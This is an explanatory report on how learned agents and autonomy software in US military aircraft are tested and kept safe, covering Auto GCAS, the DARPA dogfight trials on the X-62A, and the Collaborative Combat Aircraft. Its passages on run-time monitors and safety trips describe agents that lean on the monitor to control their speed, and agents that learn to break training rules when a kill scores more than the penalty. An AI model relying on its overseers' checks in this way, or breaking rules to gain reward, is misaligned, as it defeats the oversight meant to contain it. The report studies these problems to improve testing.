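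The pilot is the primary controller in Auto GCAS, and nobody can prove how a pilot will behave either. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

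Lockheed Martin, AFRL and NASA spent almost three decades on the research behind Auto GCAS, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Air Combat Command reported that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and representative, the failure rate was below about 0.18%, with 95% confidence. The Air Force began fielding the system on F-16s in 2014 and had it on more than 600 of them by 2016.

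AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves are strong evidence that the system works in service, especially when the pilot was unconscious, but they don't show how often it missed a danger or intervened unnecessarily.

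The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. The US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for a recovery manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and so lose its protection.

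To find out when an intervention becomes a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. From this, the designers concluded that the system could intervene without being a nuisance in the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to recover. In the altitude example, the last moment to act comes 237 metres above the floor. The jet descends 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so an intervention more than about 387 metres above the floor would be a nuisance. The monitor has to act between those two heights.

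Unnecessary interventions by the backup can ruin an uncrewed jet's mission. For example, the model might dive to hide behind a ridge and be about to pull up safely when the backup takes over and lifts the jet into view of enemy radar. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that Simplex designs in general are less useful when they underestimate what the backup can handle. Auto GCAS lets pilots choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection. For an uncrewed jet, someone would have to choose the mode before the mission or over a data link.

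### Training a model with a monitor

A pilot seldom tests the limits of Auto GCAS on purpose, but a model that learns by trial and error may come to depend on its monitor. Hamilton, Dunlap, Hobbs and colleagues investigated this with 880 simulated agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained some agents with a monitor and some without, then tested them with the monitor on and off. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions without approaching too fast.

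These are the average success rates for agents that trained with one common learning algorithm and one kind of Simplex monitor:

| Task | Penalty for triggering the monitor in training | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
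| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking, many agents had apparently learned to let the monitor control their speed. Whether an agent became dependent on the monitor varied with the random numbers used in training, so one good training run is weak evidence that the next will be good. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not rule it out. Across the experiments, agents that trained without a monitor, but with a penalty for unsafe states, were consistently among the best when they later ran without one.

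*Learning When to Act* (2026) found a benefit from training with a monitor. Without the monitor and its penalty, agents controlled a quadrotor and a cart carrying a pole much less precisely. The two papers' results may differ because their tasks and scoring formulas differ, and neither paper tested combat aircraft. Testers can easily check whether a trained model depends on the monitor by running it in simulation with the monitor off. In flight, they can count how often the backup takes over. A model is not ready for service if the backup has to intervene every few minutes to keep the jet above the altitude floor, even though the jet is technically safe.

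### When the monitor lacks a safe option or good data

Run-time assurance works only if the backup can take the vehicle somewhere safe. A ground robot can usually stop, but a jet has to keep flying, so its backup might circle at a safe height. Over enemy air defences, circling could be the most dangerous option, and the monitor cannot account for every launcher with a fixed altitude or distance limit.

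Safety limits can also conflict. For a jet near a border, a turn to avoid a mountain might lead into a neutral country's airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, so it might avoid the mountain and cross the border. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

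The monitor also needs accurate data. If the altimeter in the earlier example reads 100 metres too high, the monitor acts at a true height of 137 metres. The one-second delay uses up 100 of those metres, and the pull-up then takes the jet 100 metres below the floor. Engineers can add a buffer for measurement errors of a known size, but a broken sensor can make the backup dangerous. If the navigation system reversed up and down, for example, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore made Auto GCAS not intervene when a component it depends on has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. On an uncrewed jet, that would leave the learned model in control with no safeguard.

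Avoiding other aircraft is harder than avoiding terrain because terrain is already on a map. If the monitor needs a learned model to detect other aircraft in camera images, its safety proof depends on an unverified model.

### Why a monitor cannot easily prevent a wrong target

Run-time assurance is much better at keeping an aircraft safe than at keeping it from attacking the wrong people. A monitor can get height and speed directly from instruments and use physics to predict how they will change, but no instrument measures whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus. To stop an attack on a bus, the monitor would have to recognise the bus, which is the task that the AI model it checks may have failed.

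The backup would be the easy part, because the weapon could hold its fire. Holding fire protects bystanders but may endanger troops who are counting on the strike. A monitor can also enforce limits that don't depend on recognising the target. For example, it could block attacks outside the area or hours that the commander set, which would help a weapon meet one of the requirements of Directive 3000.09. But it would not stop an attack on a bus inside the permitted area.

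Researchers have begun to apply monitors to decisions above the level of flight control. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command would still let a car reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A computer can calculate these things, like height and speed, from a map and a few measurements, but it cannot determine a target's identity that way. Run-time assurance therefore suits flight autonomy, the software that keeps an uncrewed aircraft flying safely, far better than mission autonomy, which decides how the aircraft carries out its task.

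A second recognition model, perhaps using radar instead of a camera, could block some of the first model's errors. Testers would then need statistical trials to measure how often both models misidentify the same bus as a tank.

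## What did the Air Force learn from flying AI agents on crewed aircraft?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), DoD's agency for high-risk research, started the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. Between 2020 and 2023, ACE took learned models from simulated dogfights (close-range combat between fighters) to flights in real aircraft, with pilots in the cockpit in case a model failed. The models were agents, meaning they chose actions as well as interpreting data. ACE began with dogfighting because pilots must master those manoeuvres before they move on to missions such as escorting other aircraft, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

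### The simulated contest of 2020

DARPA first wanted to know whether an AI agent could learn to dogfight. Eight teams entered its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which simulated F-16s fought one-on-one. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest.

APL also supplied practice opponents. The simplest always flew straight and level. The most advanced learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent fights stored copies of its earlier versions. Whenever the newest version won often enough, the software stored a copy of it. The agent faced stronger opponents more often, but it continued to face weaker ones so that it would not learn tricks that worked against only one style of flying.

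The finals took place over three days in August 2020. Heron Systems, which was not one of DoD's traditional suppliers, beat Lockheed Martin in the last round by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, which started from neutral positions at various altitudes. It won mostly with accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first met. The pilot survived the early passes only in the fifth fight.

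The contest answered DARPA's question, but under conditions that favored the agent. The agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no radar or camera provides. Defense News (2024) reported that the simulated agents had also not yet learned to obey combat training rules or avoid overstressing the jet. The agent's five wins all came against the same pilot. Even if the fights were independent, five wins are only enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its loss rate is no more than 45%.

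### From the simulator to the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft, from a Cessna to a Boeing 747. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base operates it. DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones before moving to a full-size jet. The X-62A let DARPA skip the drone stage and save a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

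Agents first flew the jet in December 2022, on 12 flights that ACE shared with an Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) project on longer-range combat. APL and three companies supplied the ACE agents. The jet's opponents and weapons were simulated. AFRL reported that engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes and fly an updated agent within hours.

*Autonomy for the World* describes how Shield AI, one of the three companies, prepared its agents for flight. The company trained them by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents, then ran them on real aircraft hardware before letting them fly. Shield AI considered an agent ready to fly if it killed its opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and died in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. The company also measured how smoothly the agent flew and how accurately it aimed.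 It did not publish the scores its agents achieved.

The flights revealed problems that had not appeared in simulation. DARPA reported no major issues but some differences from the simulated results. Shield AI described one case in which pilots noticed that an agent closed in too fast for a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added that limit to its training, and the agent flew better in later tests. A simulator that rewards kills may well give a reckless approach a high score, so it helped to have an experienced pilot in the cockpit to judge the flying.

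### Turning pilots' rules into tests for agents

Human pilots practise combat under training rules that set minimum heights and distances. If someone breaks a rule, a pilot calls "knock it off" and the fight stops. The limits Shield AI listed for the X-62A kept the jet above 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet from any other aircraft.

In reinforcement learning, developers can teach such a rule through the scoring formula, for example by subtracting points whenever the agent drops below 10,000 feet. This penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them. If a kill earns 100 points and a violation loses five, an agent may learn to break the rule to get a kill. Testers therefore have to count violations after training.

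The ACE team tested agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance, training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. It did so "in advance of formal verification methods", according to a DoD statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level* (2024), so the team had test results but no mathematical proof that an agent would comply with these requirements.

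Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, said in *The AI Test Force* that the testers checked compliance in simulation and then in the air. He said one reason for caution was that a learned agent may act differently when given the same task twice. Johns Hopkins APL says its software, which connected every company's agent to the jet, included the simulated weapons, training rules and safety protocols. A shared layer like this lets testers apply one set of rules to all the agents instead of relying on each company's version.

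### Making the aircraft safe whatever the agent does

The X-62A's most important safeguard is a system of "safety trips", which engineers first proved in the late 1990s and which monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This is a form of run-time assurance with a person as the final backup. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the trips let the team hand the jet to "completely unproven robots" while keeping every test in the "low risk" category, by which he meant no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

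According to AFRL, the trips also allowed quick changes to the agents without problems getting airworthiness approval, the official finding that an aircraft is safe to fly in its current configuration. As with other run-time assurance, the approval could depend mainly on the trips, which stayed the same when an agent changed.

Engineers still have to identify the dangers that the safeguards miss. The Air Force has said little publicly about how it did this for the X-62A, but its 40th Flight Test Squadron published an analysis of similar agents on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that the agents first flew in July 2023. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) describes the analysis, which used a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This appears to be the 2023 analysis that DoD's guidebook credits with finding 50 extra safety-critical issues.

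The analysts first draw a diagram of everyone and everything that can send a command, and of the information each receives in return. They then ask how each command could cause harm. For a remote pilot's command to disable the agent, the questions might produce these answers:

| How the command could go wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The pilot does not notice that the agent is diving |
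| Giving it causes the danger | The pilot takes over during a safe turn and steers towards another aircraft |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The pilot waits until the jet is too low to recover |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent regains control before the jet is steady |

For each answer, the analysts asked why it might happen, including what the pilot would have to believe or what information the software would have to be using. They treated the agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time" and looked for situations that its surroundings could not handle.

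The XQ-58A had safeguards in the aircraft, the agent's software and the test procedures, but the analysis found gaps in them. The aircraft limited the size of each command, but it did not block dangerous combinations of commands, or a series of permitted commands that made the jet swing more and more widely. Testers could not easily change the height and speed at which the aircraft disabled the agent, so they had to fly to the real limits to test that function. The remote pilot's display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not flying.

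Bowers and Thomas judged the safeguards effective but imperfect. Some problems needed "band-aids" because the design was already fixed, and they recommended doing the analysis during design. The trips on the X-62A may have fewer gaps after decades of use, but the last problem applies to any aircraft that a person and an agent share. A pilot who is unsure which of them is flying cannot supervise the agent properly.

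### The dogfights of September 2023

After more flights in April 2023, the X-62A spent two weeks in September flying against a human-piloted F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres to gain confidence that the agents flew safely. They then let the agents attack, and ended with nose-to-nose passes. Some fights began with the X-62A at a disadvantage.

The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). This was probably the speed at which they approached each other. At that speed, 2,000 feet takes just over a second to cover, so a safety pilot had very little time to correct a late mistake. The order of the tests mattered because the testers had already watched the agents fly easier passes before the ones in which a person could help least.

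Two pilots sat in the X-62A and switched between agents. Officials told Defense News that the pilots never had to take over, and Kohler reports that nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights. Valpiani said there were no violations of the training rules during the campaign, according to The Debrief.

Zero takeovers is a good record, but it does not rule out safety trips, which can disconnect an agent without anyone touching the switch. The Air Force's statement does not include a count of these disconnections. Gray described trips as "disconcerting" because the aircraft briefly seems to be in trouble before it recovers. An agent stopped by ten trips could have the same zero takeovers as a much better agent that never alarmed its pilots or came near a limit.

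The ACE team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This helped the research because the team could correct faults found in one flight before the next. But because the software kept changing and agents from several organisations flew the aircraft, the flights were not repeated trials of one system. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights without a takeover, the record would only rule out a takeover rate above about 13% per flight, with 95% confidence.

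Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, declined to give the results of the dogfights because they are classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. He told Defense One (2024) that asking who won did not capture the purpose of the tests, which was to show that the team could test such agents safely. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed against uncrewed combat, Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, had said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It is unclear whether he meant the flights or simulations, and his claim applies only to the way the test was structured.

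Hefron's narrower claim is well supported. The team flew aggressive manoeuvres with changing, unproven agents and reported no accident. Kendall, who flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024, said ACE had contributed to his decision to proceed with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. But a safe test shows that the safety trips, pilots and rules worked together, and is much weaker evidence that an agent would be safe without them.

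### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, the X-62A's trials had not yet included real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents or any mission other than air-to-air combat.

Some of this has changed. The school had already used the X-62A in September 2024 to test a safety filter based on control barrier functions. The filter passed all 14 test points while a human pilot deliberately pushed against the limits, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its agent had practised evading missiles on the jet at more than 100 test points. Engineers had trained the agent on billions of simulated missions and could correct its code within hours of a flight, The Aviationist (2026) reported. The jet is also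 due to receive a Raytheon radar.

In spring 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). In earlier trials, the agents were given the target's position, which was one of the most artificial features of those trials. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). If no attempt failed, 27 intercepts rule out a failure rate above about 10%, but only for targets and conditions like those in the test.

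DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), moves from dogfights to combat between groups of aircraft too far apart to see each other. DARPA asked companies for proposals in November 2022 (DefenseScoop, 2022). At long range, a pilot has to act on incomplete and possibly false information. DARPA's *AIR* page lists sensors, larger battles, changing conditions and deception among the problems that earlier researchers had avoided.

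The agents for AIR fly on F-16s converted under the VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) programme. Engineers added a kit that lets an agent use the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's original software. The pilot can switch between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026).

These jets were approved using much the same logic as the X-62A. Engineers checked in a simulator that the autonomy could not exceed its flight limits "regardless of the commands given to it", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. Months of ground tests followed, covering the engines, the kit, the instruments and overall airworthiness, according to AFRL's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Pilots flew the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they worked. An agent first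 took control in July, after a test pilot had taken off from Eglin Air Force Base, and the pilot took over again to land. Developmental and operational testers work on the project together, so people who know how squadrons fight can influence the agents early.

Valpiani, who had moved to DARPA to manage AIR until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the agents in DARPA's earlier X-62A tests had "perfect" information, but the VENOM agents would use the same sensors as every other F-16 in the fleet. The plan is to start with dogfights and then increase the distance between aircraft. Agents will next fly two against two, which requires them to coordinate and divide targets, and finally four against four, which new human pilots may need one or two years to become proficient at. The agents will also face electronic warfare and simulated missiles.

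All of this was still to come in July 2026. The first VENOM flight showed that an agent could control a modified operational jet, but not that it could fight in one.

### What a weapons programme can reuse

The most useful lesson from these trials is how to organise the testing. The testers relied on safeguards that did not depend on the agent, checked the same rules in simulation and in flight, and moved to harder manoeuvres gradually. A programme for an uncrewed jet could do the same. It could also start flights early, because the agent that closed too fast had looked acceptable until a pilot flew with it.

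The safety pilot is harder to replace on an uncrewed jet. After a safety trip on the X-62A, control returns to a trained pilot in the cockpit who can feel what the aircraft is doing. An uncrewed jet needs either an automatic recovery system that works without a pilot, or a remote pilot with a reliable data link and a display that shows who is in control. Without one of these, a programme cannot justify using the X-62A's low-risk rating, because that rating depends mainly on the pilot in the cockpit.

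The agents' task was also easier than combat because the opposing F-16 pilot followed training rules and tried not to collide. An enemy may do neither, and may jam the sensors or exploit a habit that the agent learned in self-play. The dogfights also took place in controlled airspace against a designated opponent, so the agent did not have to tell a fighter from an airliner or recognize a friendly aircraft. The trials therefore provide almost no evidence about the unintended engagements that Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent, although the practice with avenues of fire provides a little.

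ACE also used simulated weapons, which left another gap in its results. Software decided whether each shot would have hit, so a kill was only as credible as the software's model of the gun or missile. The agents never had to deal with a weapon that failed to release, or with debris from a target. These problems are ordinary for operational testers, who can study them with live shots at target drones, but ACE's results cannot replace those tests.

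A weapons programme would also have to stop changing the agent at some point. Fast updates helped the ACE team learn, but each one weakened the evidence from earlier tests. A sensible sequence would be to improve the agent quickly on a crewed test aircraft, freeze it, and then run separate trials without using the results for further training.

Outsiders cannot judge how close the ACE agents came to that standard. Most public accounts come from DARPA, the Air Force and the companies that took part, all of which had reasons to present the trials as a success. Keeping the win rate secret is reasonable, because an enemy could learn from it how well the agents fight. Publishing the number of engagements, safety trips and broken rules for each version of an agent would seem to help an enemy less. Those figures would show whether the agents became safer as they changed, which matters more for trust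 than their win rate against one F-16.

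## How is the Air Force testing its uncrewed combat aircraft?

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has no cockpit, so unlike the X-62A, it carries no safety pilot who can take over when the software fails. The Air Force wants these jets to fly beside crewed fighters and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots. In April 2024 it paid two companies to build and test prototypes. General Atomics built the YFQ-42A Vengeance (formerly Dark Merlin), and Anduril built the YFQ-44A Fury. The Y marks a prototype, so the production aircraft are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. Each should cost less than about $30 million, a third of the price of an F-35, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

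### What the pilot decides

The Air Force stated in its July 2026 release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons." Only a human operator may decide to release a weapon, and that operator keeps command of the aircraft throughout. In the same release, General Dale White, who manages DoD's most critical weapons programmes, said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

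The parameters determine whether those two statements are consistent. Suppose a pilot marks one hostile jet on a screen and approves an attack, and the CCA then chooses its position and when to fire. The pilot has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 and needs no senior review. If the pilot could instead approve attacks on any bomber that enters a certain area in the next ten minutes, the software would select the targets, and the same aircraft would count as autonomous. The Air Force calls the CCA semi-autonomous, which implies the first arrangement, but its announcements do not explain what a pilot may specify or how long an approval lasts.

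If the CCA flies well ahead of the fighter, the pilot may also know little about the target beyond what the CCA's own sensors and software report.

### Two kinds of software

A CCA runs two programs. Flight autonomy handles takeoff and landing, follows a flight path and keeps the aircraft within its limits. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out an order. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the CCA, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. For example, if a fighter pilot orders a CCA to patrol an area, the mission software might plan the route and command a hard turn towards an intruder. The flight software would make the turn, but less sharply if the commanded turn would overstress the wings.

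The company that builds the aircraft also writes its flight autonomy, but the mission autonomy can come from another supplier. The two connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of standard interfaces that the government owns. Mission autonomy that complies with A-GRA should work on any compliant aircraft. The Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page says that developers can move software between aircraft "in hours rather than months".

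The commercial purpose is to stop one company from controlling both the aircraft and its upgrades. Separate programs with a defined boundary are also easier for testers to examine than a single large one. But the Air Force has not said in its announcements which parts of the mission programs are learned models. This matters for testing because, for instance, Manual 5000.101 excludes models trained by reinforcement learning.

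### Which safety evidence survives a change of software

When the Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026, it claimed in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that A-GRA and a related architecture allow rapid updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". An Air Force briefing from May 2025, *Air Dominance Architectures*, made the more defensible claim that A-GRA "minimizes" the effects on airworthiness.

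The reasoning is the same as for run-time assurance, with the flight autonomy as the safeguard. It holds only if engineers have tested the flight autonomy against commands that no earlier mission program has sent. A hundred safe flights with one supplier's program show only that the aircraft can handle the commands that program usually sends.

| Evidence from before the change | Does it still hold? |
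|---|---|
| The airframe and engine can bear the loads | Yes, while the flight autonomy enforces the same limits |
| The flight autonomy blocks dangerous commands | Yes, if engineers tested it against commands of every kind |
| A missile leaves the aircraft cleanly | Yes, at the speeds, heights and angles already tested |
| The jet keeps clear of the fighter it flies with | Only if the flight autonomy does the avoiding |
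| The jet identifies other aircraft correctly | Not if the update changes how it recognises them |
| The jet attacks only what the pilot approved | No |
| Pilots can predict what the jet will do | No |

Engineers could keep part of the sixth item valid after an update by putting a lock on the weapons, outside the mission software, that only a signal from the pilot could open. New mission software then could not fire without permission. The lock could not check that the missile was aimed at the aircraft the pilot intended, however, so testers would still have to check that after each relevant change.

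Airworthiness assessments have never covered whether an aircraft shoots at the right target. The Air Force's claim is therefore plausible for much of the evidence about flight, but it doesn't apply to the other evidence, including most of what testers must show under Directive 3000.09. A-GRA saves the Air Force from repeating slow, expensive structural tests but doesn't shorten the trials of targeting or of crews.

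Fast updates could also spread a fault that testers missed to every aircraft at once, because one of A-GRA's stated aims is to deploy new behaviours across the whole uncrewed fleet at the same time. Updating a few aircraft first would limit the damage, but different versions would then have to fly together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned that groups of autonomous systems can have weaknesses that do not appear when people test one system alone. For example, two aircraft running different versions might each leave the same enemy to the other.

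### What the Air Force learned from the XQ-58A

The Air Force approached uncrewed autonomy in stages. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes plans for a test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would steer a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A run-time monitor would step in to prevent a collision or keep the wingman inside a permitted area. The planners still wanted a safety pilot in the wingman and safety trips like those of the X-62A.

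The XQ-58A, which learned agents first flew in July 2023, has no such pilot aboard. The test squadron's hazard analysis found gaps in the remote pilot's display and in the limits on commands. These gaps matter for the CCA too, because a fighter pilot supervises it from a distance and A-GRA passes it commands from software that the aircraft's maker did not write.

By July 2025 the Air Force had moved the human supervisor into the cockpit of another aircraft. In one event, an F-16C pilot and an F-15E pilot each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58As, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System*. This is the closest public precedent for what the CCA must do, although the XQ-58A is a different aircraft.

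### First flights and mission software

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, both in California, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026) reports. In early February 2026, the YFQ-42A flew with Sidekick, a mission autonomy program from Collins Aerospace. A person on the ground sent it commands, and it carried them out for more than four hours.

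On 12 February, the Air Force announced in *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) that Shield AI had also begun flight-testing its program, Hivemind, on the YFQ-44A. On 24 February, Hivemind flew the aircraft through a set of test points. The aircraft then switched in flight to Anduril's own program, Lattice, which flew the same points.

The switch is good evidence that the interface works, at least for those two programs. Hivemind has also flown the Talon IQ, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft, which supports the claim that one program can move between aircraft. Flying both programs through identical tests on one aircraft in one day is about as fair a comparison as testers can arrange. However, the public accounts report only that both programs finished, not how closely each one followed its orders or how often a person had to intervene.

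### From inert missiles to live ones

The Air Force began weapons trials in February 2026 with inert missiles that stayed attached to the aircraft. According to *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, these flights tested the aircraft's structure, aerodynamics and compatibility with the weapons. Testers then checked the data link between aircraft and missile, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands exactly.

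In July the YFQ-44A fired a live AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" but gave few other details. In November the YFQ-42A fired the same type of missile from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A does not have, as Rogoway (2026) noted in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. An internal bay keeps the aircraft harder to see on radar, but it adds ways for a launch to fail, since the doors have to open and the missile has to drop clear.

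Both missiles flew at a "digital target", so there was no real aircraft to hit. But the aircraft fired physical missiles, whereas the weapons in the X-62A's dogfights existed only in software. Engineers had predicted how the missile would leave the aircraft, and White said the July shot let them check their models against "actual data". One success from each aircraft is weak evidence of reliability, because it rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. Neither shot tested whether the CCA can tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

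### Putting the aircraft in front of its users

Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit is responsible for finding out how the Air Force can use the CCA. The unit belongs to Air Combat Command, which will use the aircraft, rather than to the command that develops them. In spring 2026 it flew the YFQ-44A in an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, with help from the base's test wing. The Air Force described the exercise in *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* as a shift towards earlier experiments led by operators.

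The experimental testing of Anduril's YFQ-44A was the first time operators, rather than engineers or test pilots, had independently controlled a Collaborative Combat Aircraft prototype, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. The operators inspected the aircraft, loaded and unloaded weapons, started its automatic taxi and take-off, and gave it tasks in flight. By doing this work, they can find a confusing display or an awkward loading procedure while the design is still easy to change. This is not an independent operational test, because the members of an experimental unit know the aircraft far better than an ordinary squadron will and share responsibility for making the idea work.

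The exercises then became more like real operations:

- During the summer the Air Force took the CCA to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days, away from its usual test sites, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.
- By 21 September the General Atomics aircraft was flying together with crewed fighters. Trevithick (2026) reported in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* that real teaming trials were still ahead.
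- In October the Air Force reported that an F-22 had taken tactical control of a YFQ-44A in the air, according to Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.
- On 4 December Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Τα μη επανδρωμένα μαχητικά YFQ-42A και YFQ-44A της USAF*, reported that both types were to join Emerald Flag in Florida, their first large exercise with crewed fighters.

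Emerald Flag could be the most informative of these, because faults in teamwork appear only when a team operates together. But testers would learn little about how the aircraft behaves in war if nobody jams the data links or sends decoys during the exercise. In 2023, DoD's operational test office concluded that no test range was ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically (DiNardo, 2024, *Testing office moving toward portable testing kits for AI and autonomous systems*). The ranges may have improved since then, and the finding may apply less to the CCA, which is only semi-autonomous.

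### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a company airport in California. General Atomics stated in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) that nobody was hurt but the aircraft was a total loss. Investigators found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics corrected the software, technical authorities approved the change, and flights resumed about six weeks after the crash.

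David Alexander, who heads the General Atomics aircraft business, explained in Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the company's standard autopilot has flown close to 700,000 sorties, but on drones that fly long, gentle missions. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot for hard turns, which had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 flawless flights would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%, with 95% confidence. The old autopilot's record was of little help because it came from different software and gentler flying.

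The crash also weakens an assumption behind A-GRA, that trusted flight software will protect the aircraft from whatever the mission software does. In this case the flight software was itself new, and it failed. Weight and balance will matter even more once mission software controls when the aircraft releases missiles, because each release suddenly changes both. Before engineers rely on the flight software to protect the aircraft from a new mission program, they need to know that it calculates weight and balance correctly after every release, including one that leaves a missile on only one side.

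The programme as a whole lost little time because it had two types of aircraft. The Experimental Operations Unit carried on with the YFQ-44A in the same week that General Atomics stopped flying.

### Buying before the tests are finished

In 2024, the Air Force expected to order more than 100 CCAs over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. It awarded the production contracts four months early and has since raised the number it wants.

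| Decision | Test evidence public at the time |
|---|---|
| April 2024: money to build and test two prototypes | Learned agents had flown the XQ-58A and X-62A, but neither CCA prototype had flown |
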